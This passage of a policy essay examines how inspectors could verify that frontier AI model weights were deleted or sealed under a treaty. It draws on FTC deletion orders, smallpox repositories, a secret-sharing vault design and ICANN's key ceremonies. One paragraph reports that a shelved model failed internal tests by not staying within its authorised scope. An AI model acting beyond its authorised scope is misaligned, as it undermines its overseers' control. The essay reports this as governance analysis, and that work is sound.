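Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to replacing the drives. At $100 per terabyte, 100 petabytes of new storage would cost $10 million, compared with about $3 billion for the laboratory's 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices. The chips would not need replacing, because their main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. An hour without electricity would therefore achieve much of what a filling test does, if inspectors also removed or replaced the small flash memories in the servers. Filling is more useful where a government will not let inspectors handle its equipment, or wants to keep its drives.

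Watching drives being shredded is of little use unless inspectors know which drives they are. A laboratory could shred new, empty drives and keep the old ones. Inspectors should therefore arrive before the work starts, record every drive while it is still in its original server, and keep the drives in sight until they are shredded. Scher and Thiergart think inspections that count chips and install cameras are possible immediately, and inspectors could list drives in much the same way.

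Before a drive goes into the shredder, witnesses can also check the file's hash against the declaration. As with reruns of training, they would need a computer that both sides trust, because the laboratory's own computer could display the expected hash whatever the file contained. They could shred the trusted computer's drives afterwards, so that no copy of the weights left the building with it.

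### What an inspector could sign

After a well-run wipe, an inspector could honestly sign these statements:

- We recorded every drive we found at this site, and staff shredded all of them in our presence.
- One of those drives held a file whose hash matches the declared model.
- At a stated time, the equipment that remains held n bits of our random data. If its capacity is C, at most about C − n bits were free for anything else.
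- We found no working connection to the outside while the wipe was under way.

Each statement covers one site over a few days, and two of them depend on how well the inspectors searched. The second confirms that a particular copy no longer exists, but an inspector could not sign a statement that there are no others. Baker and colleagues likewise separate accounting for known data centres from making sure there are no hidden ones, but a hidden copy of a model needs only a drive small enough to keep in a desk.

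A government could still learn something from the wipe. Suppose it believes there is a 5 percent chance that the laboratory has a secret copy in the building and a 15 percent chance that it has one elsewhere, for a total of 20 percent. If staff destroy all the storage in the building, the total falls to 15 percent. It stays there however carefully the inspectors work, because a laboratory with a copy elsewhere would pass every test as easily as an honest one.

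## Orders to delete or withdraw AI models, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, regulators have ordered several companies to delete AI models. Most of the models were specialised tools, such as face recognition systems, and were much less valuable than a frontier model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, issued the first of these orders and has issued others regularly since. It relies mainly on a sworn statement from the company and does not send inspectors to watch the deletion.

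### Everalbum

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used its customers' photos to train face recognition models. The FTC alleged that the company had switched face recognition on for all users outside three US states and the European Union, with no way to turn it off. The company had also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them.

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in May 2021, required Everalbum to delete:

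- within 30 days, the photos and videos of users who had asked to close their accounts;
- within 90 days, the face embeddings (numerical descriptions of a face) of users who had not consented to them;
- within 90 days, all models and algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users.

For each item, the company had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted everything. Perjury carries up to five years in prison under federal law. The order imposed no fine for the original conduct, but the company could face civil penalties for each violation of the order.

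The statement about the models only had to confirm their deletion. A year after the order, the company also had to submit a sworn report describing in detail whether and how it was complying with each provision, including the one on deletion. But the order did not specifically require a list of the models, their hashes or their storage locations. If an engineer had forgotten a fine-tuned version on a backup drive, both documents would have been wrong, and nobody could have discovered the error by reading them.

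The order against Everalbum allowed the FTC to check the deletion but did not require the FTC or anyone else outside the company to do so. The agency could demand records and further sworn reports on ten days' notice, interview any employee who agreed to talk, and pose as a customer or supplier. It also kept its ordinary power to issue subpoenas. Everalbum had to give a copy of the order to its directors, its officers and the managers responsible for the work, and collect a signed receipt from each. Those managers would therefore know that keeping a model was illegal, but the company did not have to tell the engineers who handled the files.

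Everalbum could keep material that a court or government agency needed, for example as evidence. It had to describe what it was keeping and who required it, then delete the material and swear another statement within 30 days after the requirement ended. A treaty would need a similar exception because some frontier models are the subject of copyright lawsuits.

The FTC's order against Everalbum has no provision for copies outside the company. Everalbum had also developed its face recognition for business customers, but it did not have to tell the FTC who they were or ask them to delete anything.

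### Cambridge Analytica, WW and Rite Aid

The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica and the researcher Aleksandr Kogan used an app to collect data from at least 50 million Facebook profiles and predict people's personalities for political advertising. In December 2015, before the FTC acted, Facebook demanded that they delete the data. Kogan and SCL Elections, an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica, certified that they had done so, but other people or companies still had the data or models based on it, according to Phillips in *Opinion of the Commission*, the FTC's 2019 decision.

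Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) also investigated. According to Mother Jones' *The British Government Still Has No Idea* (2018), employees described several attempts to delete the data, but advertising tools built on it might have survived. The ICO (2020) later found data that appeared to come from the project in various places, including private Gmail accounts, and evidence that people had shared data with staff at the universities of Cambridge and Toronto. Kogan and SCL Elections had given their certificates to Facebook, not to a regulator under oath, but an oath would not have located these copies either.

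The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 was stricter than the later Everalbum order. Cambridge Analytica had to provide a sworn list of everyone with whom it had shared the data, with their addresses and phone numbers. It also had to let the FTC copy its records and computer equipment, and supply the passwords. Because the ICO had seized some of the data, the order gave the company ten days to delete that data after getting it back. An investigation can create more copies, which a deletion clause would also have to cover.

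But Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 and did not contest the case. The order was therefore a weak test of whether requiring sworn statements of deletion works, because a failed company has little to fear from a fine and few employees left to question.

| Company | What it had to delete | Deadline | Proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook data and any work product that "originated, in whole or in part" from it | 10 days | Sworn statement within 30 days, and a sworn list of recipients |
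| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos, face embeddings and models | 30 or 90 days | Sworn statements |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Children's data and models built with it | 90 days for the models | Sworn statement |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Photos, videos and anything derived from them, including models | 45 days for photos and videos | Written confirmation |

The Cambridge Analytica order is also worded more broadly than Everalbum's. A distilled model "originated" at least partly from the data used to train its parent model, even if its own developers never handled that data. Everalbum could have argued that such a model was not developed "using" its customers' biometric information.

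WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and illegally collected their health information. A federal court approved an order against the companies on 3 March 2022 (FTC, 2022). *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), a law firm's newsletter, quotes the requirement that they delete the affected models and swear that they had done so. The companies also paid $1.5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc. Agree*.

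The pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition had wrongly identified customers as criminals, had to confirm the deletion to the FTC in writing, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI governance and biometric privacy takeaways from the FTC's Rite Aid settlement*. Rite Aid also had 60 days to identify all outside companies that had received the photos or videos and instruct those companies to delete them, the HIPAA Journal reported. Independent assessors were to visit, but the FTC describes their task as reviewing Rite Aid's information security programme, not checking that the models had been deleted. The chief executive had to certify compliance with the order every year.

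### South Korea and the pirated books

In January 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered Alipay, a Chinese-owned payment service, to destroy a model it had built for Apple to score whether customers were likely to have enough money for their purchases. Alipay had built the model with data from the payment company Kakao Pay. The commission found that Kakao Pay had sent Alipay data on about 40 million users without their consent, and fined it about 6 billion won. A Korean regulator cannot search servers abroad on its own authority, so the commission had to rely more on Alipay's word than the FTC did on Everalbum's.

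The 2025 settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic required Anthropic to delete data but not the models it had trained. Authors had sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A judge ruled that training on the books was fair use under copyright law, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the downloaded files and any copies made from them.

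### Is deletion a fair penalty?

In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that model deletion can be grossly disproportionate. The FTC's usual wording covers any model trained even partly on unlawful data, which he calls a "no bad bytes" rule. He imagines that training GPT-4 on Shakespeare had been illegal. Shakespeare's complete works are about 1.18 million tokens, or about 0.000009 percent of the 13 trillion that OpenAI reportedly used. The rule would still require OpenAI to delete the whole model, even though a model trained without Shakespeare could probably write code and translate about as well.

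Supporters often compare deletion to disgorgement, a remedy that makes wrongdoers give up their profits. Wilf-Townsend objects that disgorgement covers only the profit that comes from the wrong itself. He also worries that the threat of deletion in private lawsuits could turn a small claim into one that endangers a whole company. The New York Times has asked a court to order the destruction of all OpenAI models trained on its articles, but no court had yet ruled on the remedy when he wrote. He wants courts to consider how much the company was at fault, how much deletion would burden each side and the public, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough.

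Most defenders of the remedy had made their case before his article appeared. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum order an "important course correction", as the JOLT Digest reported. In earlier settlements, Google paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion, but both kept models and algorithms developed with the data. Another commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, argued that a company should not profit from illegally collected data or from any algorithm built with it. Deletion also saves regulators from estimating the algorithm's value.

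A model can also keep causing harm after its training data has been deleted. The law professor Tiffany Li calls this an "algorithmic shadow". Researchers have extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages of training data from ChatGPT. A model trained on private records can also infer sensitive facts about people who do not appear in those records.

Wilf-Townsend accepts most of these arguments. He thinks the FTC's deletion orders so far may have been proportionate, because the models seem to have depended heavily on the unlawful data. The disagreement is therefore mainly about large general models. The FTC has not always required deletion. Its 2023 order against the camera maker Ring excused deletion where it was "technically infeasible", and the FTC let Amazon keep its existing models that same year in a case over children's voice recordings.

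His objection is weaker against a treaty, which would require deletion because a model was dangerous, not because of a tiny part of its training data. But a compute threshold is a crude measure of danger and would cover some harmless models. Sequestration is a narrower remedy that might be enough, and it would preserve a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Withdrawn models still exist

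AI companies have also taken models out of service without deleting them. In 2026 Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US export controls. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology but do not require its owner to destroy it, and a company can end a suspension only if it still has the model's weights.

OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model produced by initial training and planned to train it further. In the hypothetical laboratory's accounts, initial training took nine times as much compute as all post-training and derivatives combined. A developer that shelves the finished model but keeps the base model can therefore make another version with relatively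 little compute.

Withdrawal is much easier to check than deletion. Anyone with an account can try to use the model and see whether it responds. This shows whether the public has lost access, but not whether the company's own staff have.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on older models and the possibility that models have interests of their own. Its earlier safety policy, by contrast, had included a deletion commitment.

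A duty to delete would force Anthropic to break its promise to preserve released models. The law would normally override a voluntary pledge, so the company could not use the pledge as a defence. But a company that takes preservation seriously will keep backups in several places, and inspectors would have to find them all. The company would also have a reason to oppose deletion during treaty negotiations. The pledge could help inspectors check a first declaration, because the company could not plausibly claim that it had deleted an old released model to save space.

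Sequestration would avoid most of the conflict. Anthropic promised to keep the weights, not to keep the models available, so a sealed copy could satisfy both the pledge and a treaty. The company might want regular cryptographic proof that the vault still held the copy.

### Why an oath is worth less between rivals

A sworn statement is useful within one country because the person who signs it can be punished for lying. Suppose a company could save $191 million, one estimate of the cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra, by secretly keeping a model it had promised to delete. If it expects a 5 percent chance of being caught, a fine would have to exceed $191 million / 0.05 = $3.82 billion to remove the incentive. Few regulators could impose a fine that large. But an executive who signs a false statement risks prison, while most of the benefit goes to the shareholders.

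The threat of prosecution for a false declaration disappears when a government wants to keep the model, because the official who signs the declaration is following orders and the prosecutors work for the same government. The other country can't put the official on trial unless he travels there.

An engineer at an American company who reports a hidden model to the FTC helps enforce her own country's law, but she could be charged with espionage if she reported a secret government copy to a foreign inspector. The visits to an inspectors' office that Baker and colleagues propose would help her report unnoticed, but would not protect her if her government found out.

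Oaths would still help a government that intended to comply. It has to rely on its companies to list all their models, and some companies may want to hide one. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to make violations a crime at home, and an AI agreement could require the same for false declarations. This would make an honest government's declaration more accurate, but would not give its rival much reason to believe it.

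A treaty could partly replace subpoenas by giving inspectors a right to records and interviews. Searches without the owner's consent would be much harder to arrange, and the Cambridge Analytica case shows why they are important. The company reportedly offered to let the ICO inspect its premises. The ICO instead obtained warrants and seized several servers, some of which the company had disconnected from its systems. The Register's *Brit privacy watchdog reports on political data harvests* (2018) reported that the ICO pointed out that the inspection on offer would have missed the disconnected servers. Research Live's *Cambridge Analytica ‘not involved’ in EU referendum, finds ICO* reported that the company had also been planning to move its data abroad to avoid regulators. A British warrant would not have been enough to seize it there.

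## Smallpox virus: two declared stocks and the vials found later

Cambridge Analytica's data survived in places nobody had listed because people could copy it freely. Smallpox virus poses a similar problem because a laboratory can grow more from a tiny sample and give some away without depleting its own stock. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. Humans are the only natural host of variola virus, which causes the disease, so after that a new outbreak could realistically come only from virus that someone had kept.

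### From 75 laboratories to two

The World Health Organization (WHO) began looking for laboratory stocks of smallpox virus in 1975. *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (Fenner and colleagues, 1988) describes how WHO staff wrote to governments and to the directors of 823 virus laboratories, and searched medical journals for other laboratories that had worked with the virus. All but five of 181 countries replied, and 74 laboratories had the virus. China did not reply, but an institute in Beijing had it too.

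In May 1976 the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, urged laboratories to destroy any smallpox virus stocks they did not need. WHO asked most holders to destroy their stocks or send them to one of two centres, the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta or a research institute in Moscow. It also asked governments to report the results. By July 1977, 57 laboratories had destroyed or transferred their stocks.

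Most of them gave up little. They had kept the virus to compare with samples from patients who might have smallpox, and soon there would be no such patients. The remaining holders took six more years:

| End of year | 1977 | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 | 1983 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratories with declared stocks | 18 | 13 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Laboratories gave up their stocks faster because of an accident in 1978, when virus from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, caused two cases of smallpox. Arita and Breman (1979), in *Evaluation of smallpox vaccination policy*, warned that the stocks in at least 12 laboratories were a real danger to eradication. Five of the eight European laboratories that still had the virus gave it up by the end of 1979. South Africa's health ministry held out longer. According to Fenner and colleagues, it dropped its objections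 largely because scientists had copied the whole genome as separate, non-infectious DNA fragments, so the genetic information would be kept even if the virus was given up.

The count of 75 laboratories was too low. Virologists in several laboratories declared in good faith that they had no variola virus and later found some. Forgotten stocks turned up in California and Tanzania in 1979. Some laboratories may also have had the virus under another name. Between 1964 and 1975, researchers reported a new "whitepox" virus from monkeys and other animals, but it was variola, which had most likely contaminated their cultures.

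A survey of laboratories could not have found every holder of the virus. In northern China, practitioners of variolation, an old method of immunising people by deliberately infecting them with smallpox, kept infectious material in sealed jars with honey and renewed it by infecting family members. This caused outbreaks in the 1960s, the first about six years after the last reported cases in the area. WHO learned of the outbreaks only in 1984, four years after it had declared smallpox eradicated.

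### How WHO supervises the two repositories

Russia moved its stock in 1994 from Moscow to VECTOR, a state virology centre near Novosibirsk. The Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) puts the collections at about 450 samples in Atlanta and 120 at VECTOR, and notes that WHO has an inventory of each.

An advisory committee with members from every WHO region has overseen all research with the live virus since 1999. According to WHO (2022), the two repositories propose projects and the committee reviews them, but both repositories also have permanent representatives on the committee. Other laboratories may receive fragments of the virus's DNA, but no more than 20 percent of the genome at any time. These laboratories may not pass the fragments on or insert them into related viruses.

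A 2007 World Health Assembly resolution requires WHO to inspect each repository every two years and publish the report after removing sensitive details. WHO (2018) describes a five-day inspection of the CDC in May 2017. The inspectors read logbooks, examined the electronic inventory and watched archived video of staff moving material. Only two of them could enter the long-term store. Two representatives of VECTOR came as observers but had to leave for the team's private discussions. The inspectors saw nobody handle the virus because WHO schedules visits during maintenance shutdowns, when inspectors can reach areas that are otherwise hard to enter.

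Inspections have not always kept to the two-year interval. WHO's list of published reports, *Variola virus repository safety inspections*, includes none for VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023. WHO had postponed a visit because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The latest inspections were at VECTOR in November 2025 and at the CDC in April and May 2026, when inspectors found nothing that needed immediate correction (WHO, 2026).

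Inspectors can judge from this whether the declared stock is held safely. Their mandate covers only storage and research at the two declared sites, so they do not search the rest of either country for more virus. Even a perfect count of the vials would not reveal whether someone had grown a new sample from one and taken it away. WHO does not control the freezers either. When one at the CDC failed in April 2021, staff moved the samples to another and informed WHO in writing, according to FluTrackers' *One of the CDC's repository freezers for variola virus smallpox collection*. Each government can open its own store without the other's consent, which a jointly locked vault would require.

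### A secret programme and a cardboard box

Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, said the Soviet Union secretly produced smallpox virus as a weapon at Zagorsk, near Moscow, while it hosted one of the two repositories. Donald Henderson, who had led WHO's eradication campaign, repeated the allegation at a vaccine meeting in 2003. The site belonged to the defence ministry and remained closed, so outsiders could not tell whether it still held any virus. The allegation is based on people's accounts, and no international inspection has confirmed it. WHO's arrangements would not have exposed such a programme, because inspectors go only where a government has declared virus.

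Fenner and colleagues recognised in 1988 that a country might keep a secret military stock of the virus. They suggested that if a country began vaccinating against smallpox again, others would suspect it of planning to use the virus. A government that kept a forbidden AI model would not need to take any comparably visible precaution.

The United States also had an undeclared stock, apparently without knowing it. In July 2014 the CDC announced that vials of smallpox virus had been found on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. They were in a cardboard box in a Food and Drug Administration refrigerator and probably dated from the 1950s, according to ContagionLive's *Is the U.S. a Pandora's box of laboratory biosafety failures?*. Six were labelled variola. The CDC took the vials to Atlanta, where a genetic test confirmed overnight that they contained variola DNA,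 and some of the virus was still alive. Infection Control Today's *CDC issues statement newly discovered smallpox specimens* reported that the CDC had informed WHO and planned to destroy the samples after further tests. The CDC's director expected the NIH to search the entire campus for other stray material, according to ISHN's *CDC chief on recent lab incidents* (2014).

By then, there had officially been two repositories for more than 30 years. The United States had no obvious reason to hide a few old vials when it lawfully kept hundreds of samples in Atlanta. Under a treaty that treated every undeclared copy as a violation, it would still have been in breach all that time. The NIH case is a reason to treat a party more leniently if it finds and reports a forgotten AI model itself, even years after the correction period has ended, although a dishonest party could exploit that leniency.

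Vials can also be wrongly labeled as smallpox. In November 2021 a worker cleaning out a freezer in Pennsylvania found vials marked "smallpox". Tests showed that they contained vaccinia, the virus used in the vaccine, as SciTechDaily (2021) reported.

### Four decades of postponed destruction

WHO originally meant to destroy the last two stocks as well. Its expert committee on these viruses first proposed a date in 1986, and governments have been postponing the decision ever since:

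| Year | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| 1986 | The committee recommends destruction in October 1987 |
| 1990 | It again favours destruction, once scientists have made enough progress in recording the virus's genes |
| 1994 | It votes unanimously for destruction, with most members favouring June 1996; the World Health Assembly later postpones this to June 1999 |
| 1999 | Five of its nine members vote for immediate destruction, but the Assembly keeps the stocks |
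| 2011 | The Assembly defers the decision again |
| 2024 | The Assembly endorses keeping the stocks, with a review in 2029 or sooner |

The first argument for destroying the virus is the risk of accidents like the one in Birmingham. Countries that had suffered smallpox most recently especially feared its return, according to the Institute of Medicine, and supporters believed that an agreement to destroy the virus would make its release less likely, though they accepted that unknown stocks might survive. Some opponents argued that people should not knowingly wipe out a species. Fenner and colleagues considered this concern misplaced because human activity was already causing extinctions on a large scale.

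Scientists who wanted to keep the virus hoped to learn how it causes disease, but the possibility of hidden stocks gave them a more urgent argument. The United States had supported destroying the virus by June 1996, but its agencies disagreed, and in 1995 a panel of civilian advisers reviewed the question. The panel favoured eventual destruction but recommended waiting until researchers had tested drugs and vaccines against smallpox, because terrorists or a hostile state might have unregistered stocks. It added that if the government did not give this work enough priority to finish it in three to five years, that would be a sign that nobody needed the virus.

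The research did produce treatments, and by 2022 regulators had approved three drugs for smallpox: tecovirimat, brincidofovir and Russia's NIOCH-14. The European Union also approved tecovirimat for mpox, a related disease that spread worldwide that year. By 2019 WHO's advisory committee saw no need for live virus in vaccine development beyond the studies it had already approved, and its members were divided on whether smallpox tests required it. The committee still considered live virus necessary for developing more drugs, according to *Smallpox eradication*, a commentary by the People's Health Movement, which campaigns for the virus to be destroyed.

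The mpox outbreak strengthened the case for keeping the stocks. WHO's *Provisional Summary Record of the Eleventh Meeting* (2024) reports that the United States said that January that they should be destroyed only when the world was ready for an outbreak and researchers no longer needed them. Russia wanted to use live virus to develop more drugs. Thailand still favoured destruction and argued that countries wanting to keep the virus should pay to make the resulting vaccines and treatments affordable for poorer countries. The American condition is reasonable, but it has no test of when the world is ready and, unlike the 1995 advisers' proposal, no time limit.

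### Rebuilding a virus from its sequence

Fenner and colleagues predicted in 1988 that molecular biologists would be able to reassemble the virus from copied pieces of its DNA. In 2018 researchers at the University of Alberta reported making horsepox, a close relative, from synthetic DNA. The complete genome of at least one strain of smallpox, about 186,000 letters long, has been public since the 1990s. At two bits per letter, it takes up less than 50 kilobytes. The rule that other laboratories may have only 20 percent of the genome covers physical DNA, but anyone can download the full sequence.

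Synthesis weakened one argument for keeping the virus, because scientists could in principle make it again after destroying it. It also weakened the case for destruction, because destroying the two declared stocks would no longer put the virus permanently out of reach. A WHO advisory group concluded that the risk of smallpox returning "has changed" and that countries should update their preparations, according to PHM. Both sides could use this conclusion, but it helped those who wanted live virus for testing drugs. By 2024 even Russia, which wanted to keep its stock, was calling for measures against illegal use of the published sequences.

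PHM argues that destroying the stocks in 1996 would have prevented the risk of synthesis, because nobody had sequenced the virus by then. This is doubtful, because in 1990 the expert committee required progress on sequencing before the stocks could be destroyed, and it reviewed that progress before its 1994 vote. The plan was to save the virus's genetic information and then destroy the virus. Saving the information first would defeat the purpose of deleting an AI model, because the saved information would be a copy of the model.

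### From vials to weights

Smallpox virus and model weights are both small, and holders can copy either without reducing the original, so inspectors depend heavily on declarations. Gathering the declared copies at a few sites is still worthwhile because it leaves fewer places where copies can be stolen or forgotten. WHO achieved this mostly by writing letters, but most laboratories no longer needed the virus, whereas an AI company would be giving up a valuable product. The last two holders of the virus were the two superpowers, and both have resisted destroying their stocks. An AI agreement would likewise face the strongest resistance from the United States and China, which have most of the models it would cover.

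Model weights are easier to hide than smallpox virus in several ways. The CDC keeps its virus in the vapour of liquid nitrogen. At higher temperatures the virus gradually dies, and the material variolators used rarely stayed infectious for a year. A hard disk needs no freezer, and its owner can copy the file exactly to a new disk before the old one fails. Working safely with live virus takes trained staff and a maximum-containment laboratory, and the new laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow took more than three years to build and test. An engineer with access to a model can copy it in half an hour. Virologists can also recognise smallpox virus from its genes even if the strain is new to them, whereas a hash cannot identify a model once it has been altered.

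Model weights are in one respect easier to control than smallpox virus, because a hidden model is useless without suitable chips, although a small cluster may be enough. A single person infected with smallpox could start an outbreak without any equipment.

Keeping a model under seal also has a defensive use. Virologists used their stocks of smallpox virus to identify suspicious samples, and inspectors could similarly compare a preserved model's answers with those of a suspected hidden copy.

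## A jointly locked vault for model weights: a worked design

The United States and Russia can each open their own smallpox freezers without the other's consent. A vault for model weights would need a lock that neither side could open alone. Suppose State A has agreed to take a two-terabyte model out of use but wants to keep it. State B is its rival, and a neutral body employs technicians whom both governments accept. Together they would go through six steps:

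1. Inspectors check the file against the hash in A's declaration.
2. The parties jointly create an encryption key and split it into shares.
3. A computer that both states have vetted encrypts the file, and the parties store the encrypted copy and the shares in different places.
4. A's staff wipe the declared originals in front of inspectors.
5. Inspectors check regularly that the encrypted copy and the shares still exist.
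6. The parties either reopen the vault or destroy the key.

A matching hash in the first step shows that the file is the one A declared, but A could have declared two terabytes of random numbers and kept the real model. The vetted computer should also run the file on a few hundred questions. If A's company sells access to the model, inspectors can compare the answers with the ones its customers get. A model that no outsider has used is harder to check. Inspectors could test whether it is as capable as its declared training compute suggests, but a slightly worse version of the real model might pass.

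### A key that nobody has seen

An encryption key is a random number, often 256 bits long. Without it, the encrypted file, or ciphertext, is useless. If one party chose the key, it could keep a copy, so all the parties have to contribute to the key, and none of them should ever see the whole key.

Secret sharing makes this possible. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on the line. Two shares determine the line, and therefore the key, but one share does not. The arithmetic is modulo 97, meaning that after every calculation one adds or subtracts 97 until the result lies between 0 and 96.

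Suppose the secret is 42 and the line is 42 + 15x. At x = 1, 2 and 3, the line gives the shares 57, 72 and 87, which go to State A, State B and the neutral body respectively. A and B can together work out that the line rises by 72 − 57 = 15 per step, so its value at x = 0 is 57 − 15 = 42. B and the neutral body can also recover the secret, because their shares give the same rise, 87 − 72 = 15, and 72 − 2 × 15 = 42.

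A cannot learn anything about the secret from 57 alone. If the secret were 90, a slope of 64 would also give A this share, because 90 + 64 = 154, which is 57 modulo 97. For each of the 97 possible secrets, exactly one slope would give A this share. A real system does the same with a prime number larger than any possible key.

Someone still had to choose 42 in this example. To avoid that, each party can draw its own line in secret and send the other two only the value at their position. Everyone then adds up the three values for their own position:

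| Line drawn by | Line | Value for A (x = 1) | Value for B (x = 2) | Value for the neutral body (x = 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State A | 20 + 50x | 70 | 23 | 73 |
| State B | 80 + 33x | 16 | 49 | 82 |
| Neutral body | 39 + 29x | 68 | 0 | 29 |
| Sum, modulo 97 | 42 + 15x | 57 | 72 | 87 |

State A receives 16 and 68 and adds its own 70 to get 154, which is 57 modulo 97. The shares are the same as before, but this time nobody has calculated 42. A dishonest party could send values that do not lie on one line, and then the vault would never open. To prevent this, practical versions require each party to commit to its line first, in a form that lets the others check the values they receive.

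### Two consents or three

The parties also have to decide how many shares it takes to open the vault. The table compares three rules over ten years. It assumes that each year, each holder has a 1 percent chance of permanently losing its share and a separate 1 percent chance that a thief copies it. These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that losses and thefts are independent across holders.

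| Rule | Who can open the vault | Who can keep it shut | Chance that lost shares make it impossible to open | Chance that thieves get enough shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-of-two (A and B) | Both states together | Either state | 18% | 0.9% |
| Two-of-three | Any two parties | Any two parties | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Three-of-three | All three together | Any one party | 26% | 0.1% |

A two-of-three rule prevents one stubborn government from causing a deadlock, but A and the neutral body could open the vault without B, which is what B most wants to prevent. B and the neutral body could also read A's most valuable secret. Both states would have a reason to bribe or threaten the neutral body's staff.

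A three-of-three rule prevents any two parties from colluding to open the vault, but it gives the neutral body a veto that neither state is likely to want. It is also the easiest rule to disable by accident, because the vault can't be opened if any one party loses its key.

Under a two-of-two rule, B could keep A's model locked up for ever by doing nothing, or by claiming to have lost its share. A might accept this risk if B's best model sat in a second vault under the same rule, since each state could then retaliate. The threat of retaliation would be weaker if one model were much more valuable than the other.

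Accidental loss is easier to manage than collusion because each state can back up its own share or split it again among its own offices. Regular checks also help. Under two-of-three, replacing any lost share within a year cuts the ten-year risk of loss from 2.6 percent to about 0.3 percent. Rival governments would therefore probably prefer two-of-two, with the neutral body storing the ciphertext and running the procedures but holding no share. The neutral body should get a share only if both states want it to be able to enforce a reopening rule even when one of them objects.

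The parties can also make a stolen share useless by periodically replacing all the shares. They jointly create a new line whose secret is 0, such as 20x, and add it to the old one. The secret stays at 42, but the shares change from 57, 72 and 87 to 77, 15 and 50. A thief who copied A's old 57 and later steals B's new 15 would calculate 2 × 57 − 15 = 99, which is 2 modulo 97, instead of 42. This works only if the holders destroy their old shares and the thief has not already collected two of them.

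### How the internet protects its root key

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, already guards the system's root key in a similar way. The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses, and the root key lets computers check that the answers are genuine. According to ICANN (2023), the key is a file kept in hardware security modules at two sites, Los Angeles and Culpeper, Virginia. These devices store a key and do the calculations with it internally, so users get the results without seeing the key. ICANN's modules destroy their contents if someone opens, drops or shakes them.

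Every three months, at least a dozen people meet at one of the sites to use the key. Some of them have access to the smartcards that switch on the module, while others know the combination of a safe or hold keys to the room. People elsewhere have to let them into the building. The ceremony follows a script and lasts three to eight hours. Independent auditors watch in person, and anyone else can watch a livestream. Between ceremonies the equipment stays in tamper-evident bags. If a bag goes missing or someone opens it without permission, ICANN no longer trusts what was in it.

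The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) manages the key for ICANN, and its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. Three of seven outside volunteers, called crypto officers, must take part to activate a module. Seven other volunteers hold shares of a master key that protects the backups, and five of them can rebuild it. No person or organisation may hold the whole master key, and each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share.

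The crypto officers' control is weaker than it sounds because their smartcards stay at the site, in deposit boxes with two locks each. According to APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021), IANA has one of the two metal keys to each box and the officer has the other. The PIN adds no protection because the policy sets it to 11223344 for every card. Someone who broke into three boxes and had a module could therefore use the root key without the officers.

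This became a practical question in March 2020, when the pandemic threatened the next ceremony. One of IANA's options was to drill open the boxes of three representatives. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the cards without their owners present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. In the end, four representatives sent their metal keys to staff, who stood in for them at the April ceremony, as Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reported.

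This was a reasonable solution for the internet because everyone wanted the ceremony to go ahead. Rival governments could not count on such goodwill. If state B kept its share in a box on state A's territory, A could drill the box open during a crisis, so each state should keep its share on its own territory.

The root key also shows how the rightful owners can lose access. In February 2020 a safe jammed the day before a ceremony, and a locksmith needed 20 hours to drill out the lock, according to The Register (2020). It was the first delay in ten years. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) states that the contents were never at risk. Even so, a vault that opened only once would need a similar margin for breakdowns.

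Obsolete equipment would be a bigger problem for a vault meant to last for decades. *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (Davies, 2023) announced that the manufacturer of the root key's modules was leaving the business and had no successor product. The modules could not export the key to another company's device. IANA planned to buy spares and look into reconditioning old units with new batteries, to keep the modules working for at least five years.

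IANA could also make another key. It abandoned one generated in April 2023 and generated a replacement a year later. The replacement took over on 11 October 2026, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. A and B could not replace a model this way if the last module able to decrypt it failed. The shares should therefore be enough to rebuild the key in any manufacturer's device.

IANA can also limit the harm from theft by making a new key. If someone may have copied the root key, IANA can stop using it and the copy soon becomes worthless, whereas a model's owner has no way to disable a stolen copy.

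### Sealing the file

The encryption should take place on A's territory. A already has the model, so its guards can concentrate on keeping the weights from B, while B's experts make sure nobody copies the key. The encrypting computer has to hold the assembled key in memory for a short time. At one gigabyte per second, encrypting the file would take about 33 minutes.

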